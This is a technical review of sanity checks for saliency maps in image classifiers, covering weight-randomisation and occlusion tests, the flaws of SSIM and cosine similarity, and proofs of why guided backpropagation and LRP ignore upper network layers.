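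SSIM has a different weakness. For each patch, it compares the means μ, the variances σ² and the covariance σ_AB of maps A and B:

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

C₁ and C₂ are small constants that depend on the range of the values. The left factor compares the average brightness of the patches, and the right factor measures whether their values vary together. Averaging over all patches gives the score for the whole map.

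Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that uncorrelated noise does almost as well as possible in a test that rewards low SSIM. Hold the means and variances fixed and suppose that the covariance is not negative. Only the right factor contains the covariance, and it grows with it, so the absolute value of SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero. The left factor is never larger than 1 in absolute value, because 2ab cannot exceed a² + b². The minimum is therefore at most

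C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Suppose two patches have equal means, so that the left factor is 1, and each has a variance of 0.04. Let C₂ be 0.0009, the usual value for scores between 0 and 1. A covariance of 0.03 gives 0.0609/0.0809, or 0.75, while a covariance of zero gives 0.0009/0.0809, or 0.011. Random colouring would get the lower score, so it would appear to depend strongly on the network.

The theorem excludes negative covariance, which could bring the score to zero or below. This hardly matters in practice, because 0.011 is already about as low a score as a tester would ask for. Changing the measure doesn't remove the problem. Binder and colleagues prove corresponding results for rank correlation, which is zero when the rankings are unrelated, and for the mean squared difference, which is largest in that case.

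They started looking for such an explanation because two kinds of test gave conflicting results. Guided backpropagation had failed the weight test, but it did well in Binder and colleagues' occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced each map's 30 highest-scoring regions one by one with patches from a blurred copy of the photograph and recorded how far the network's output for the class fell. Guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation substantially outperformed gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

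Noise is part of the explanation. In deep ReLU networks, gradients vary so abruptly between neighbouring inputs that they statistically resemble noise, an effect known as gradient shattering. Noisy maps have little covariance with anything, including each other, so their similarity after randomisation is low, which counts as a good score. Noise need not be the only reason gradient maps pass, since every value in them is computed from the weights, but a lower similarity is no evidence of a better explanation. Binder and colleagues conclude that the score can be used to decide whether randomisation affects a map, but not to rank the methods that pass. They also attribute part of the disagreement to the randomisation itself, which leaves some of the network's behaviour intact when it starts at the output.

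### Scaling the maps

Different methods produce scores of very different sizes, so the tester has to scale the maps before computing SSIM or the mean squared difference. Rank correlation needs no scaling, because dividing all of a map's scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

Binder and colleagues object to the scaling that Adebayo and colleagues used, because dividing by the largest absolute value makes the whole comparison depend on one extreme pixel. Such extremes are unstable. In random draws from a normal distribution, for example, the maximum keeps growing as the number of draws increases. They divide by the root mean square instead, which uses all H × W pixels:

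a / √((1/HW) · Σ a²)

The average squared score is then 1. They prefer this to the standard deviation, which measures distance from the map's average, because the average has no particular meaning, whereas a score of zero means that a pixel contributed nothing. The scaled scores have no fixed limits, so they suit comparison rather than display.

With this scaling, the mean squared difference between two maps is 2 minus twice the average of their product. Unrelated maps with an average near zero therefore score about 2. In their experiments, Binder and colleagues found that gradient and integrated gradients scored close to 2, which they consider conspicuous because pure noise would give the same value.

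Extreme pixels can also raise SSIM, making unrelated maps look alike. Suppose that one pixel in each map has a value of 50, while the others are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Dividing by 50 shrinks the variance of an ordinary patch to about 0.00013, far below C₂. Two unrelated patches then score 0.0009/0.00117, or 0.77, slightly more than the strongly related patches in the earlier example, because C₂, which should only prevent division by zero, now determines the result. For the same reason, two completely blank patches score 1.

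Adebayo and colleagues calibrated their scores by comparing maps with pure noise. This comparison is unlikely to reveal the problem, because the high variance of noise keeps the denominator large.

### Two repaired versions of the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two changes to the weight test. One reduces noise in the maps before comparing them, and the other does not use a similarity score.

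Their *smooth* version applies SmoothGrad's averaging to both networks' maps, using N copies of the image with random noise ηᵢ added, and compares the averages. With e for the trained network's map, ê for the randomised network's map and ρ for any similarity score, such as SSIM, the result is

ρ( (1/N) Σ e(x + ηᵢ), (1/N) Σ ê(x + ηᵢ) )

Hedström and colleagues chose N = 50 because the results changed little with more copies, even 300. They tested seven methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two standard networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Averaging strongly raised the SSIM of gradient-based maps, so these methods looked less sensitive to the weights than they had without averaging. It barely affected guided backpropagation and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation. This pattern would be expected if noise had made the gradient-based methods look more sensitive than they were.

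However, the gap between the methods narrowed only slightly. The largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging can remove therefore accounts for roughly a tenth of the gap, and the rest must have other causes, such as real differences in how the methods use the weights.

The smooth version requires at least 50 times as many maps, and the tester has to choose the amount of noise. Averaging gradient maps also turns them into SmoothGrad maps, so the result no longer describes the raw gradient map that a user would see. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that noisiness is arguably a property of the saliency method and that removing it may bias the evaluation.

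Their *efficient* version compares only the original network with a fully randomised one. It sorts the pixel scores of each map into 100 bins and calculates the entropy, which measures how widely the scores spread over the bins. If pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

and the result of the test is the relative rise

(H(ê) − H(e)) / H(e)

If the scores of the trained network's map fall equally into two bins, the entropy is log 2, or 0.69. If they spread evenly over four bins after randomisation, the entropy is log 4, or 1.39, and the result is 1. The reasoning is that a random network's output is less orderly, so a faithful map of it should be less orderly too. Sorting the scores into bins accounts for differences in scale and preserves the signs.

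But entropy doesn't depend on where the pixels are, so shuffling a map's pixels leaves it unchanged. If randomisation moved the bright region from a dog to a cat without altering the distribution of scores, the result would be zero. A result near zero therefore doesn't show that a map ignores the network. Hedström and colleagues also warn that the result can vary with the size of the object and that other tasks may need a different number of bins.

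They ran the efficient version with ten methods on ImageNet, MNIST and Fashion MNIST. No method was consistently best. Guided backpropagation ranked above gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. As a control, they included maps of random numbers, which should rank last. These scored lower than in the original test, but in some settings they still ranked slightly above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or the ε-rule of layer-wise relevance propagation. Because the ranking can place random numbers above a real method, it is weak evidence for guided backpropagation or against any other method.

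Hedström and colleagues then evaluated the tests themselves. A reliable test should give nearly the same results after a slight disturbance of the image or the weights, and clearly different ones after a severe disturbance. They combined these requirements into a score from 0 to 1 and applied it in 16 settings, which paired four network-dataset combinations with four groups of methods. Of the two new versions, the efficient one had the highest average score in nine settings and the smooth one in the other seven. Each new version scored below the original in four settings, and many differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. No version scored above 0.74. The new versions are modest improvements, and neither makes the results precise enough to choose between methods that pass.

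### A cosine similarity of 0.96 between unrelated rankings

Cosine similarity, another common score, can miss a complete change in the ranking. *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) presents a small vision transformer for medical images that produces its own saliency map. The network divides the image into 196 patches, calculates the evidence for each class in every patch, and averages it across patches to get the class score. To draw the map, it turns the evidence into positive numbers that add up to 1.

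Angelakis compared the maps before and after randomising all the weights, using 28 images from seven medical datasets. The comparison included methods that work on any such network. Attention rollout traces how strongly the patches draw on one another across layers, and its gradient version also uses the class score. RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the prediction changes. The overlap in the table is the share of the top tenth of patches that the two maps have in common, which would be about 0.10 by chance.

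| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to patches | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

The network's own map hardly changed as measured by cosine similarity. But the order of its patches became slightly negatively correlated with the original order, and its top patches overlapped with the original top patches no more than expected by chance. With so few images, the negative correlation suggests that the two orders are unrelated rather than reversed.

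Cosine similarity is high here because it does not subtract each map's average first. If two patches score 1.2 and 0.8 in one map and 0.8 and 1.2 in the other, their order is reversed, yet the cosine similarity is 1.92/2.08, or 0.92. If the scores are all positive and vary by a fifth of their average, two unrelated maps have a cosine similarity of about 0.96. In that case, the measure mostly reflects that both maps are positive and smooth.

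Cosine similarity is less misleading for maps that are mostly near zero with a few high regions, because their average is small compared with their variation. *What Pixels Are Enough?* randomised a whole network and reported a cosine similarity of 0.357 for its maps. This is not far from the Pearson correlation of 0.278, which, unlike cosine similarity, subtracts the averages.

In the table, the top patches of integrated gradients overlapped more than twice as much as chance would predict, and more than those of the network's own map. This contradicts Angelakis's claim that integrated gradients is the most clearly sensitive method by every measure used. The two methods rank in opposite orders by cosine similarity and by top-patch overlap. Multiplication by the input is a plausible cause of the high overlap, since it favours the same patches in both maps.

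### What to report

The most informative comparison uses the map in the form its users will see. If the software displays absolute values, a comparison of signed scores doesn't show whether anyone could notice the change. Reporting the signed result as well shows whether the display discards information that depends on the network. The main comparison should keep signs only where they are meaningful. Hedström and colleagues kept them for most methods, but used absolute values for SmoothGrad and only positive values for Grad-CAM.

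For methods that multiply by the input, a report should also give the results without the multiplier and on only the pixels that differ from the baseline. Rank correlation and the overlap of the highest-scoring regions complement each other, because rank correlation covers the whole map and the overlap covers the part people are most likely to look at. SSIM is hard to interpret unless the report states the scaling and constants used.

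Any of these scores needs reference values from the same method and the same images. One reference value comes from comparing the maps of two independently randomised networks, which shows how similar unrelated maps are. Sundararajan and Taly in effect made this comparison when they found a score of 0.424. Another comes from comparing the trained network's maps of an image and a slightly noisy copy, which shows how much the maps vary when nothing important has changed. If the two scores are close, the method is too noisy for the weight test to reveal much.

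The number of images and the spread of scores across them also matter. *Playing the Network Backward* tested whether the same photographs change most under different methods. Across 565 photographs, the similarity scores for gradient maps and for a form of layer-wise relevance propagation had a correlation of only −0.10 to 0.30, depending on the network and the measure. Within a single method, rank correlation and the HOG score mostly identified the same photographs as having changed most, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.82 between the two measures. A few hand-picked photographs could therefore make one method look sensitive and another insensitive, even if a larger sample would show little difference between them.

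## Choosing which layers to randomise and which task to test on

Cascading randomisation starts at the output, so some lower layers keep what they learned until the last stage, and an accurate map should still show their effect. If the maps look alike before and after randomisation, the method may be insensitive to the network, or randomisation may have changed the network less than the tester assumed. Maps may also look alike because the photograph contains only one object, which very different networks may all respond to.

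### Features that the lower layers ignore

Binder and colleagues divide a partly randomised network into two parts. The lower layers φ keep their trained weights, and the upper layers g become random:

f(x) = g(φ(x))

If changing a pixel doesn't change φ(x), it doesn't change f(x) either, because g receives the same input. This is true whether g is trained or randomised. An accurate map must therefore give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomisation, which makes the two maps more alike.

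Binder and colleagues kept the trained weights of VGG-16 up to layer 12 and randomised everything above it, using five different sets of random weights. They then computed LRP maps of three ImageNet photographs for the classes "tench", "golf ball" and "church". The outline of the fish, the contours of the fingers, the golf ball and the flagstick stood out both before and after randomisation, while the lake, the skin and the grass scored low both times. They also mapped the summed activations of layer 12, which do not depend on a class, and the lake and the grass already scored low there.

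The argument is exact only for pixels that have no effect on φ(x). If a pixel has a weak effect, the upper layers can amplify or suppress it, so its score may rightly change. The demonstration also relies on three photographs compared by eye. If a map made without reference to any class already resembles the map for "tench", users learn less from the "tench" map about why the network chose "tench", because much of the map shows what the lower layers respond to in general.

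### Large activations in random layers

A random layer multiplies its inputs by random weights, so a large activation usually contributes more to the result than a small one. Binder and colleagues prove a version of this for a single unit whose weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero. Suppose the unit receives n_L large activations and n_S small ones, and every large one is at least K times as big as every small one. If the large activations make a positive contribution in total, the probability that the small ones contribute at least as much is no more than

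1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(K · √(n_L / n_S))

For groups of equal size and K = 10, this is 3.2 per cent. With nine small activations for every large one, it rises to 9.3 per cent.

In the supplement to their paper, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) estimated these probabilities for real networks, using activations from 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared the top 5 to 15 per cent of activations in a layer with the bottom 10 to 50 per cent. In the upper layers of ResNet-50, the probability was at most about 5 per cent, and it was practically zero in some layers because so many of their activations are zero. It reached about 20 per cent near the input, and about 30 per cent in the lower layers of EfficientNet-B0. Large activations are therefore likely to dominate, but this is less certain in the early layers.

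The further step from activations to saliency maps requires a method that gives a higher score to an input that contributes more. Binder and colleagues prove that gradient times input and one form of LRP do this. Their proof doesn't cover the plain gradient, because if a unit multiplies an activation a by a weight w, the gradient with respect to a is w, however large a is. A gradient map can therefore change more than a gradient-times-input map without being more accurate.

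This argument accounts for similarity between unsigned maps better than between signed ones. A random weight is as likely to be negative as positive, so a large activation stays important but may switch from evidence for the class to evidence against it. Binder and colleagues agree that the test is especially misleading when it uses absolute scores. Some agreement in sign can survive randomisation, though. In a ReLU network without positive biases, a method that shares out a positive class score gives each layer a positive total, because a ReLU is active only when the positive contributions to it outweigh the negative ones.

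The theorem concerns one unit, and the evidence that it extends to a whole network is mainly the VGG-16 maps.

### Signals that bypass the random layer

In a residual network, or ResNet, each block adds its result to its own input. The route that carries the input past the block's layers is called a skip connection. Randomising a layer inside the block leaves this route intact. Binder and colleagues approximate the class score as a sum of two parts, where θ stands for the random weights:

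f(x; θ) ≈ A(x; θ) + B(x)

Only A depends on the random weights. Suppose B supplies 8 points of a class score of 10 and A supplies 2. If randomisation lowers A's contribution to −1, the score falls to 7, and an accurate map still shows all of B's contribution.

They tested this on ResNet-34 by randomising a single layer in its last block. The scores of the 1,000 classes before and after randomisation were clearly correlated, so the network's output had changed only partly. LRP can separate the relevance passing through the skip connection from the relevance passing through the weights. The skip-connection part of the map stayed almost the same and the other part changed a great deal, but the skip-connection part was larger, so the complete map barely changed. A method that produced an entirely new map here would have misrepresented the network.

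This objection is strong against randomising one layer at a time but weaker against the cascade. The cascade first randomises the final layer, which turns features into class scores. A skip connection can still carry learned features upwards after that, but the new class scores have no systematic relation to the old ones.

The arguments about trained lower layers do not apply at the end of the cascade, when every layer has been randomised. Large activations may still keep the maps somewhat similar, because random filters also respond more strongly to an edge than to a plain surface. But in the 2018 experiments, guided backpropagation's maps did not visibly change even at that point.

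### Top-down, bottom-up or all at once

The order of randomisation determines which of these effects can interfere with the test.

| Order | What is still trained after the first step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Top-down | Everything below the output layer | Trained lower layers can rightly keep the maps similar |
| Bottom-up | Everything above the first layer | A map that depends only on the lowest layers passes immediately |
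| All at once | Nothing | The result does not show which layers the map depends on |

Binder and colleagues suggest that bottom-up randomisation might partly solve the problem of large activations, because it destroys the features that produce them, but they did not test this. However, once the first layer is random, the trained upper layers receive meaningless input, so the later steps can reveal little. The test can therefore fail to show that a method ignores the upper layers, which is the fault that the top-down cascade is best at detecting.

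Randomising all layers at once avoids having to choose an order. *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) introduced the efficient version of the test, which does this, and Hedström and colleagues presented it again in 2024. Complete randomisation is the clearest way to test whether a map depends on the learned weights at all, but it would have missed SmoothGrad's insensitivity to the top layers in the study of apple leaves.

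Binder and colleagues also propose two corrections to the top-down test. A tester could compare the maps only at pixels to which the trained lower layers respond, or remove the part of the map that comes through skip connections. Either correction has to suit the architecture, so the test would no longer work the same way for every network. In an earlier version of their paper (2022), they doubted that anyone could easily improve the top-down test, because they could not say which practical property of a trained network it measures.

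A simpler precaution is to report how much the class scores changed at each stage, along with the maps. If the scores barely changed, an accurate method should produce a similar map. If the map looks the same even though the scores bear no relation to the original ones, the viewer can't tell from the map that the network now behaves differently.

### Why occlusion tests rank the methods differently

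Some of the methods that do worst under randomisation do well in the occlusion test. In ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP beat the gradient-based methods under occlusion but lost to them in the cascade. In their supplement, they report that LRP's advantage over the gradient-based methods also appeared on 5,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects.

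The occlusion test changes the image to find out whether the highlighted regions matter to the trained network's prediction, while the weight test randomises the network's weights to find out whether the map for the same image changes. A method can do well in one and badly in the other. For example, a method that marks textured areas whatever the network's weights are will do badly in the weight test, but it will often mark the right regions if the network relies on texture. Noise in gradient maps makes the two results differ more, because it lowers the maps' similarity after randomisation without helping them find the right regions.

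Someone who uses a map to look for faults in a network needs the map to look different when the network is faulty, and a random network is an extreme case of a faulty one. Binder and colleagues therefore go too far when they object that a mostly random network is implausible and that the cascade seems unrelated to any use of a well-trained one. However, a random network is a poor model of the faults that developers normally face, such as recognising wolves by the snow around them.

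The occlusion test has a corresponding weakness, which Binder and colleagues acknowledge. A photograph with blurred or grey patches is unlike the images the network was trained on, so its class score may fall for that reason or because the network has lost the evidence. The result also depends on what replaces the hidden regions. Binder and colleagues used patches from a blurred copy because these keep the colours and remove only the texture. But blurring hardly changes a plain surface, so this choice may favour methods that highlight edges and texture, including guided backpropagation.

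An experiment by Zimmermann and Loho shows how serious the problem can be. They replaced pixels in 566 ImageNet photographs with the image's average colour, starting with each map's highest-ranked pixels, and measured how far VGG16's class score fell as the first 20 per cent were replaced. Higher values mean a faster fall. Guided backpropagation reached 2.30 in its best setting and integrated gradients 1.85, in agreement with Binder and colleagues. But a map of random numbers reached 1.59, while Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, reached only 1.25. Grad-CAM++ removes whole regions, while a random map scatters uniform dots over the photograph. Since a random map contains no information about the evidence, the dots most plausibly lowered the score by disrupting the network's filters everywhere.

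Neither ranking is therefore enough to decide which method is best. If a method completely fails the weight test, its map would highlight the same regions even if the network stopped using them, so a good occlusion result doesn't make up for the failure. A method that passes the weight test still needs evidence that the regions it highlights matter.

### Images with only one thing to highlight

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object to the tasks used in the original experiments. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A network trained to read digits relies on the strokes, but an untrained network may also respond mainly to them. Accurate maps of both networks could then highlight the digit, and their similarity would not help us judge the saliency method. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that ImageNet causes a similar problem, because its photographs often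 show a single centred object that matches the label.

They express the objection as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The task determines which images the tester uses and what the trained network has learned. The image and the network together determine the map. Yona and Greenfeld call the task a confounder, which is a common cause that can distort a comparison, because it influences both the network and the images. Their remedy is to measure the change in the map for several tasks and to average the results, giving more weight to tasks that are more likely to have produced the image. With e(x, M) for the map of image x and network M, Mₜ for the network trained on task t and M′ for the untrained network, the average change is

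Σₜ [e(x, Mₜ) − e(x, M′)] · P(t | x)

If reading digits is the only task, the sum has a single term, which is the original test.

In the graph, the size of the change depends on the task, so a result from one task may not hold for another. The task is not quite a confounder, because the tester uses the same image for both networks and decides which network to randomise, so the task cannot distort the comparison through the choice of images. The average across tasks is also a lenient criterion, since a large change on one task is normally enough to make it differ from zero.

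Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to a different part of the image than an untrained one. They compared gradient maps, which had passed the 2018 tests, with guided backpropagation maps, which had failed them.

In the half-digit task, they deleted half of the digit from about half of the MNIST images and trained a network to recognise the incomplete ones, which it did perfectly. They then made saliency maps for complete digits. Guided backpropagation had earlier produced almost the same map for a network trained to read digits as for an untrained network. For the network trained on the half-digit task, the map was clearly different from the untrained network's, even though the image was still an ordinary digit.

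In the added-shape experiment, each image showed a digit with a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added. One network learned to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, both with 99 per cent accuracy on new images. In the examples, both saliency methods highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and the maps of an untrained network looked different from either.

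The paired-image experiment used small photographs from ten ImageNet classes, split into two groups of five. Each new image combined a photograph from one group, such as an espresso, with a photograph from the other, such as a baboon, in random positions. The correct label was always the class of the photograph from the espresso's group. Yona and Greenfeld adapted a pretrained ResNet18 to this task until it labelled about 77 per cent of the test pairs correctly. With either saliency method, the adapted network's maps highlighted only the espresso. Maps from an untrained ResNet18 and from the pretrained one before adaptation highlighted both photographs.

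These results show that guided backpropagation can respond to training, which the failures of 2018 had seemed to rule out. They are weaker evidence that it explains a prediction. Yona and Greenfeld judged a small number of example maps by eye and reported no similarity scores. They also compared networks with different training, which may differ in their lower layers as well as their upper ones, so a method that ignored the upper layers could still produce different maps. The comparison using the photograph of a cat and a dog, by contrast, involved only one network, and guided backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for the two classes. The findings are compatible if its maps show which objects a network's lower features respond to but not which object supports a particular class.

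If the objection about single-object images is right, accurate maps of a trained and an untrained network both show the digit, and the saliency method is not at fault. But its map is still uninformative, because the viewer could already see the digit and cannot tell from the map whether the network has learned anything. Many medical scans also show a single object, a body part in the centre. For someone deciding whether to look at maps of such scans, a failure on ordinary images counts against using them, and success on specially designed images is little help.

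Yona and Greenfeld mainly oppose rejecting a method for every purpose, and the reply doesn't justify doing so. They accept that methods independent of the network are unsuitable for debugging, but conclude that the weight test may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods, since gradient and guided backpropagation both pass their version. They recommend asking which method is better for a given task. The most useful test set for that comparison contains ordinary images from the intended application and some designed images in which the tester knows which object determines the label.

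Accurate maps can differ even when the image contains a single centred object. A trained network could distinguish a 3 from an 8 by the gaps on the left side of the 3, but there is no reason to expect an untrained network to favour those gaps. If the two networks' maps agree stroke by stroke, the lack of other objects is not enough to explain the agreement.

### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in a photograph and names the object's class. A saliency method can produce one map for the class of an object and another for each of the four coordinates of its box. The photograph usually contains other objects, so each map has more than one thing to highlight.

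In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the randomisation tests to three detectors trained on COCO: Faster R-CNN, SSD and the more recent EfficientDet-D0. They used guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad's averaging, and randomised the weights from the output downwards. They compared the maps by SSIM and rated them by eye on six criteria, such as whether the randomised detector's map looked like the output of an edge detector. The highest possible rating was 7.

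| Detector | Guided backpropagation, with or without averaging | Integrated gradients, with or without averaging |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. The table supports this for two of the detectors, but their conclusion is less surprising given why guided backpropagation rates highly on EfficientDet-D0. That detector contains no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation cannot apply its special rule and works like the plain gradient. Its success there doesn't show how it behaves in a network with ReLUs.

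The low rating on Faster R-CNN has a different cause. Its randomised maps showed a checkerboard pattern, which gave them a high SSIM with the original maps even though the centre of the pattern moved across the image. Someone looking at such a map would mostly see an artefact of the architecture.

For the label test, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a version of SSD on sonar images of marine debris with random class labels and disturbed bounding boxes. All the methods passed, but for some objects only the texture and the strength of the scores changed, so they recommend checking each class separately.

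The evidence is limited because the weight test used only 15 images, and the verdicts are inconsistent. Padmanabhan and colleagues say in their discussion that all the methods pass the weight test, but in their conclusion they say that only EfficientDet-D0 produces maps that pass both tests. The study is less useful as a ranking of detectors than as a warning that a saliency method may behave differently in a new architecture.

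### The test as one diagnostic among several

In their 2026 paper, Zimmermann and Loho cite the criticism by Binder and colleagues and use the weight test only as a "complementary diagnostic tool". They judge their methods mainly by whether the highlighted pixels affect the class score, whether they lie on the object and whether the map stays stable when the image changes slightly. The weight test still revealed that SplitLRP was insensitive to the last three layers of VGG16. They traced this to very large values in the backward pass, which make changes in those layers almost irrelevant to the map.

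They are less cautious about their other new methods, SplitCAM and SplitGrad, and take low similarity scores as proof that these methods depend exceptionally strongly on the weights. That claim depends on the similarity measure. The maps from these methods changed more than those from all the established methods by SSIM, with scores of 0.09 to 0.32 against 0.35 for the plain gradient, but they changed much less than the gradient maps by the HOG score, with 0.68 to 0.80 against 0.19.

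Comparing some of their weight-test results with the results of replacing the highest-ranked pixels shows that one is a poor predictor of the other. Layer numbers indicate where in VGG16 they computed the map.

| Method | Rank correlation after randomisation | Fall in class score over the first 20 per cent of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.102 | 1.851 |
| Layer-CAM, layer 14 | 0.123 | 2.474 |
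| SplitLRP, layer 7 | 1.000 | 2.291 |
| SplitLRP, layer 26 | 0.999 | 1.473 |
| Random map | Not reported | 1.585 |

SplitLRP was equally insensitive to the randomised layers at layers 7 and 26 of the network. At layer 7 it still found influential pixels better than integrated gradients did, but at layer 26 it did worse than random numbers.

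## Finding out why a method ignores the model

When a saliency method fails the weight test, the cause is how it passes the class score back to the pixels. Mathematical work has traced most of the known failures to methods that discard negative values during this step. But some edges appear in a map even when the method discards nothing, as a network with a single filter shows.

### Edges from one random filter

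Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that slides one filter w of 3 by 3 weights over a grey image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results, a step called sum-pooling. With (w∗x)ᵢⱼ for the filter's response at position i, j, the output is

l(x) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU((w∗x)ᵢⱼ)

Let aᵢⱼ be 1 where the response is positive and 0 elsewhere. A change in one pixel affects only the nine responses whose window covers that pixel. An active unit passes the change on, multiplied by one of the filter's weights, and an inactive unit blocks it. Away from the border, the gradient is therefore

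∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₘ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ · wₖₘ

with k and m running from −1 to 1. For a given filter, only the pattern of nine zeros and ones differs from pixel to pixel. In an area of uniform brightness all nine units are in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge the pattern changes, and the gradient changes with it.

For example, take a row of pixels in which dark pixels of brightness 1 are followed by bright pixels of brightness 5. A random filter multiplies the left neighbour by 0.6, the pixel itself by −0.9 and the right neighbour by 0.2. The response is negative in the uniform areas, so the units there are off. The only active unit is at the last dark pixel, where the response is 0.6 − 0.9 + 1.0 = 0.7. The gradient is therefore 0.6, −0.9 and 0.2 at the three pixels around the edge and zero everywhere else. If all three weights change sign, the gradient becomes 0.7, −0.8 and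 0.3 at the same pixels and 0.1 elsewhere. The edge stands out in both maps, although the values depend on the filter.

Adebayo and colleagues tentatively suggest that the same principle applies to stacked layers. This can't be a full explanation, because gradient maps of deep networks with random weights look like noise. A likely reason for the difference is that sum-pooling gives every unit the same positive weight, while the upper layers of an ordinary classifier multiply the units by a mixture of positive and negative weights, which scrambles the pattern. Guided backpropagation removes the negative signals, so the result is closer to the sum-pooling case.

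### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, prove that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image in a random network, regardless of the class. Their network has one layer of N random filters, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores.

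Take one patch y of the image. Guided backpropagation adds up the filters that responded to this patch, each multiplied by the weight that connects it to the class score, and leaves out every filter whose connecting weight is negative. A random filter is equally likely to point in any direction, but it responds only if it points to the same side as the patch, that is, if w·y > 0. Averaged over many such filters, the sideways parts cancel and only the direction of the patch remains:

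average of w over all filters, counting non-responding ones as 0 = (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖

Here c is the standard deviation of the weights and ‖y‖ is the length of the patch vector. Putting the patches back in place reassembles the image. The class affects only the connecting weights, and once the negative ones are gone, their average is the same positive number for every class.

The ordinary gradient keeps both positive and negative connecting weights. These average to zero, so the patches cancel and the map is noise. DeconvNet, the deconvolution method that preceded guided backpropagation, discards negative signals but passes positive ones back even to filters that didn't respond. The filters then average to zero, so this map is also noise. If the network contains max-pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small window, the backward signal returns mostly to filters that did respond.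 DeconvNet then behaves much like guided backpropagation, though with texture-like artefacts.

The proof assumes independent, normally distributed weights with mean zero and a large number of filters. It also treats all patches as equally strong. When patches differ in strength, the formula scales them to the same strength, so the recovered image loses differences in contrast between regions. The number of filters needed grows with the number of weights in each, so small filters help. A convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units. Nie and colleagues extend the argument to deeper networks by showing that the signals arriving at the first layer are still approximately independent and normal.

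The assumption about the weights no longer holds after training. Learned filters in the first layer respond mainly to edges, so uniform patches disappear from the map, and higher convolutional layers filter out parts of the background. Nie and colleagues therefore call the result partial image recovery. They argue that the class still has no effect on the map in a trained VGG-16, because any two units in its first fully connected layer produce almost the same picture when their signals are propagated back to the pixels. They infer this from the units' similar weight histograms, which are weak evidence because two units can have the same distribution of weights attached to quite different features.

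The measurements by Nie and colleagues are better evidence. For 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they computed maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between them. The average distance was far smaller for guided backpropagation and DeconvNet than for the gradient. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as "busby", a tall fur hat. The maps from guided backpropagation and DeconvNet barely changed, while the gradient map changed a great deal. Nie and colleagues count this in the gradient's favour, but gradient maps for two classes were also far apart in a VGG-16 with random weights, so a large change doesn't prove that the map marks what matters for the class.

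They also loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a chosen layer and left the rest random. The guided backpropagation map looked almost the same as in the fully trained network once the convolutional layers up to the start of the last group had their trained weights. Randomising only the first layer made the map blurry. Guided backpropagation therefore depends on learned weights, but mainly on those near the input.

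The 2018 result that guided backpropagation's maps stayed the same at every stage of the cascade was partly an error. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, obtained different maps and confirmed a bug in the original code, which had kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when the early layers changed. The insensitivity to the upper layers is real, and it is what matters to anyone who wants to know why the network chose one class over another.

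### Why later layers can only rescale the map

Sixt and colleagues found the same fault in most forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), but with a different mathematical cause. The clearest case is the positive-only form of LRP, with α = 1 and β = 0. The related methods deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation use the same rule.

For each layer l, collect the shares in a matrix Zₗ, whose entry in row i and column k is the share of unit k's relevance that goes to unit i below. No entry is negative, and every column adds up to 1. With v for the relevance at the output, the map is a product of matrices:

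map = Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ · v

Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of more and more such matrices tends to a matrix of rank 1, in which every column is a multiple of a single vector c. Such a matrix has the form cγᵀ, where γ lists the multiples, so

(cγᵀ)v = (γᵀv)c

The bracket on the right is a single number, so the map has the pattern c whatever v is. The class and the upper layers can only change the pattern's strength or reverse its sign. Software rescales maps before display, so the change in strength is usually invisible.

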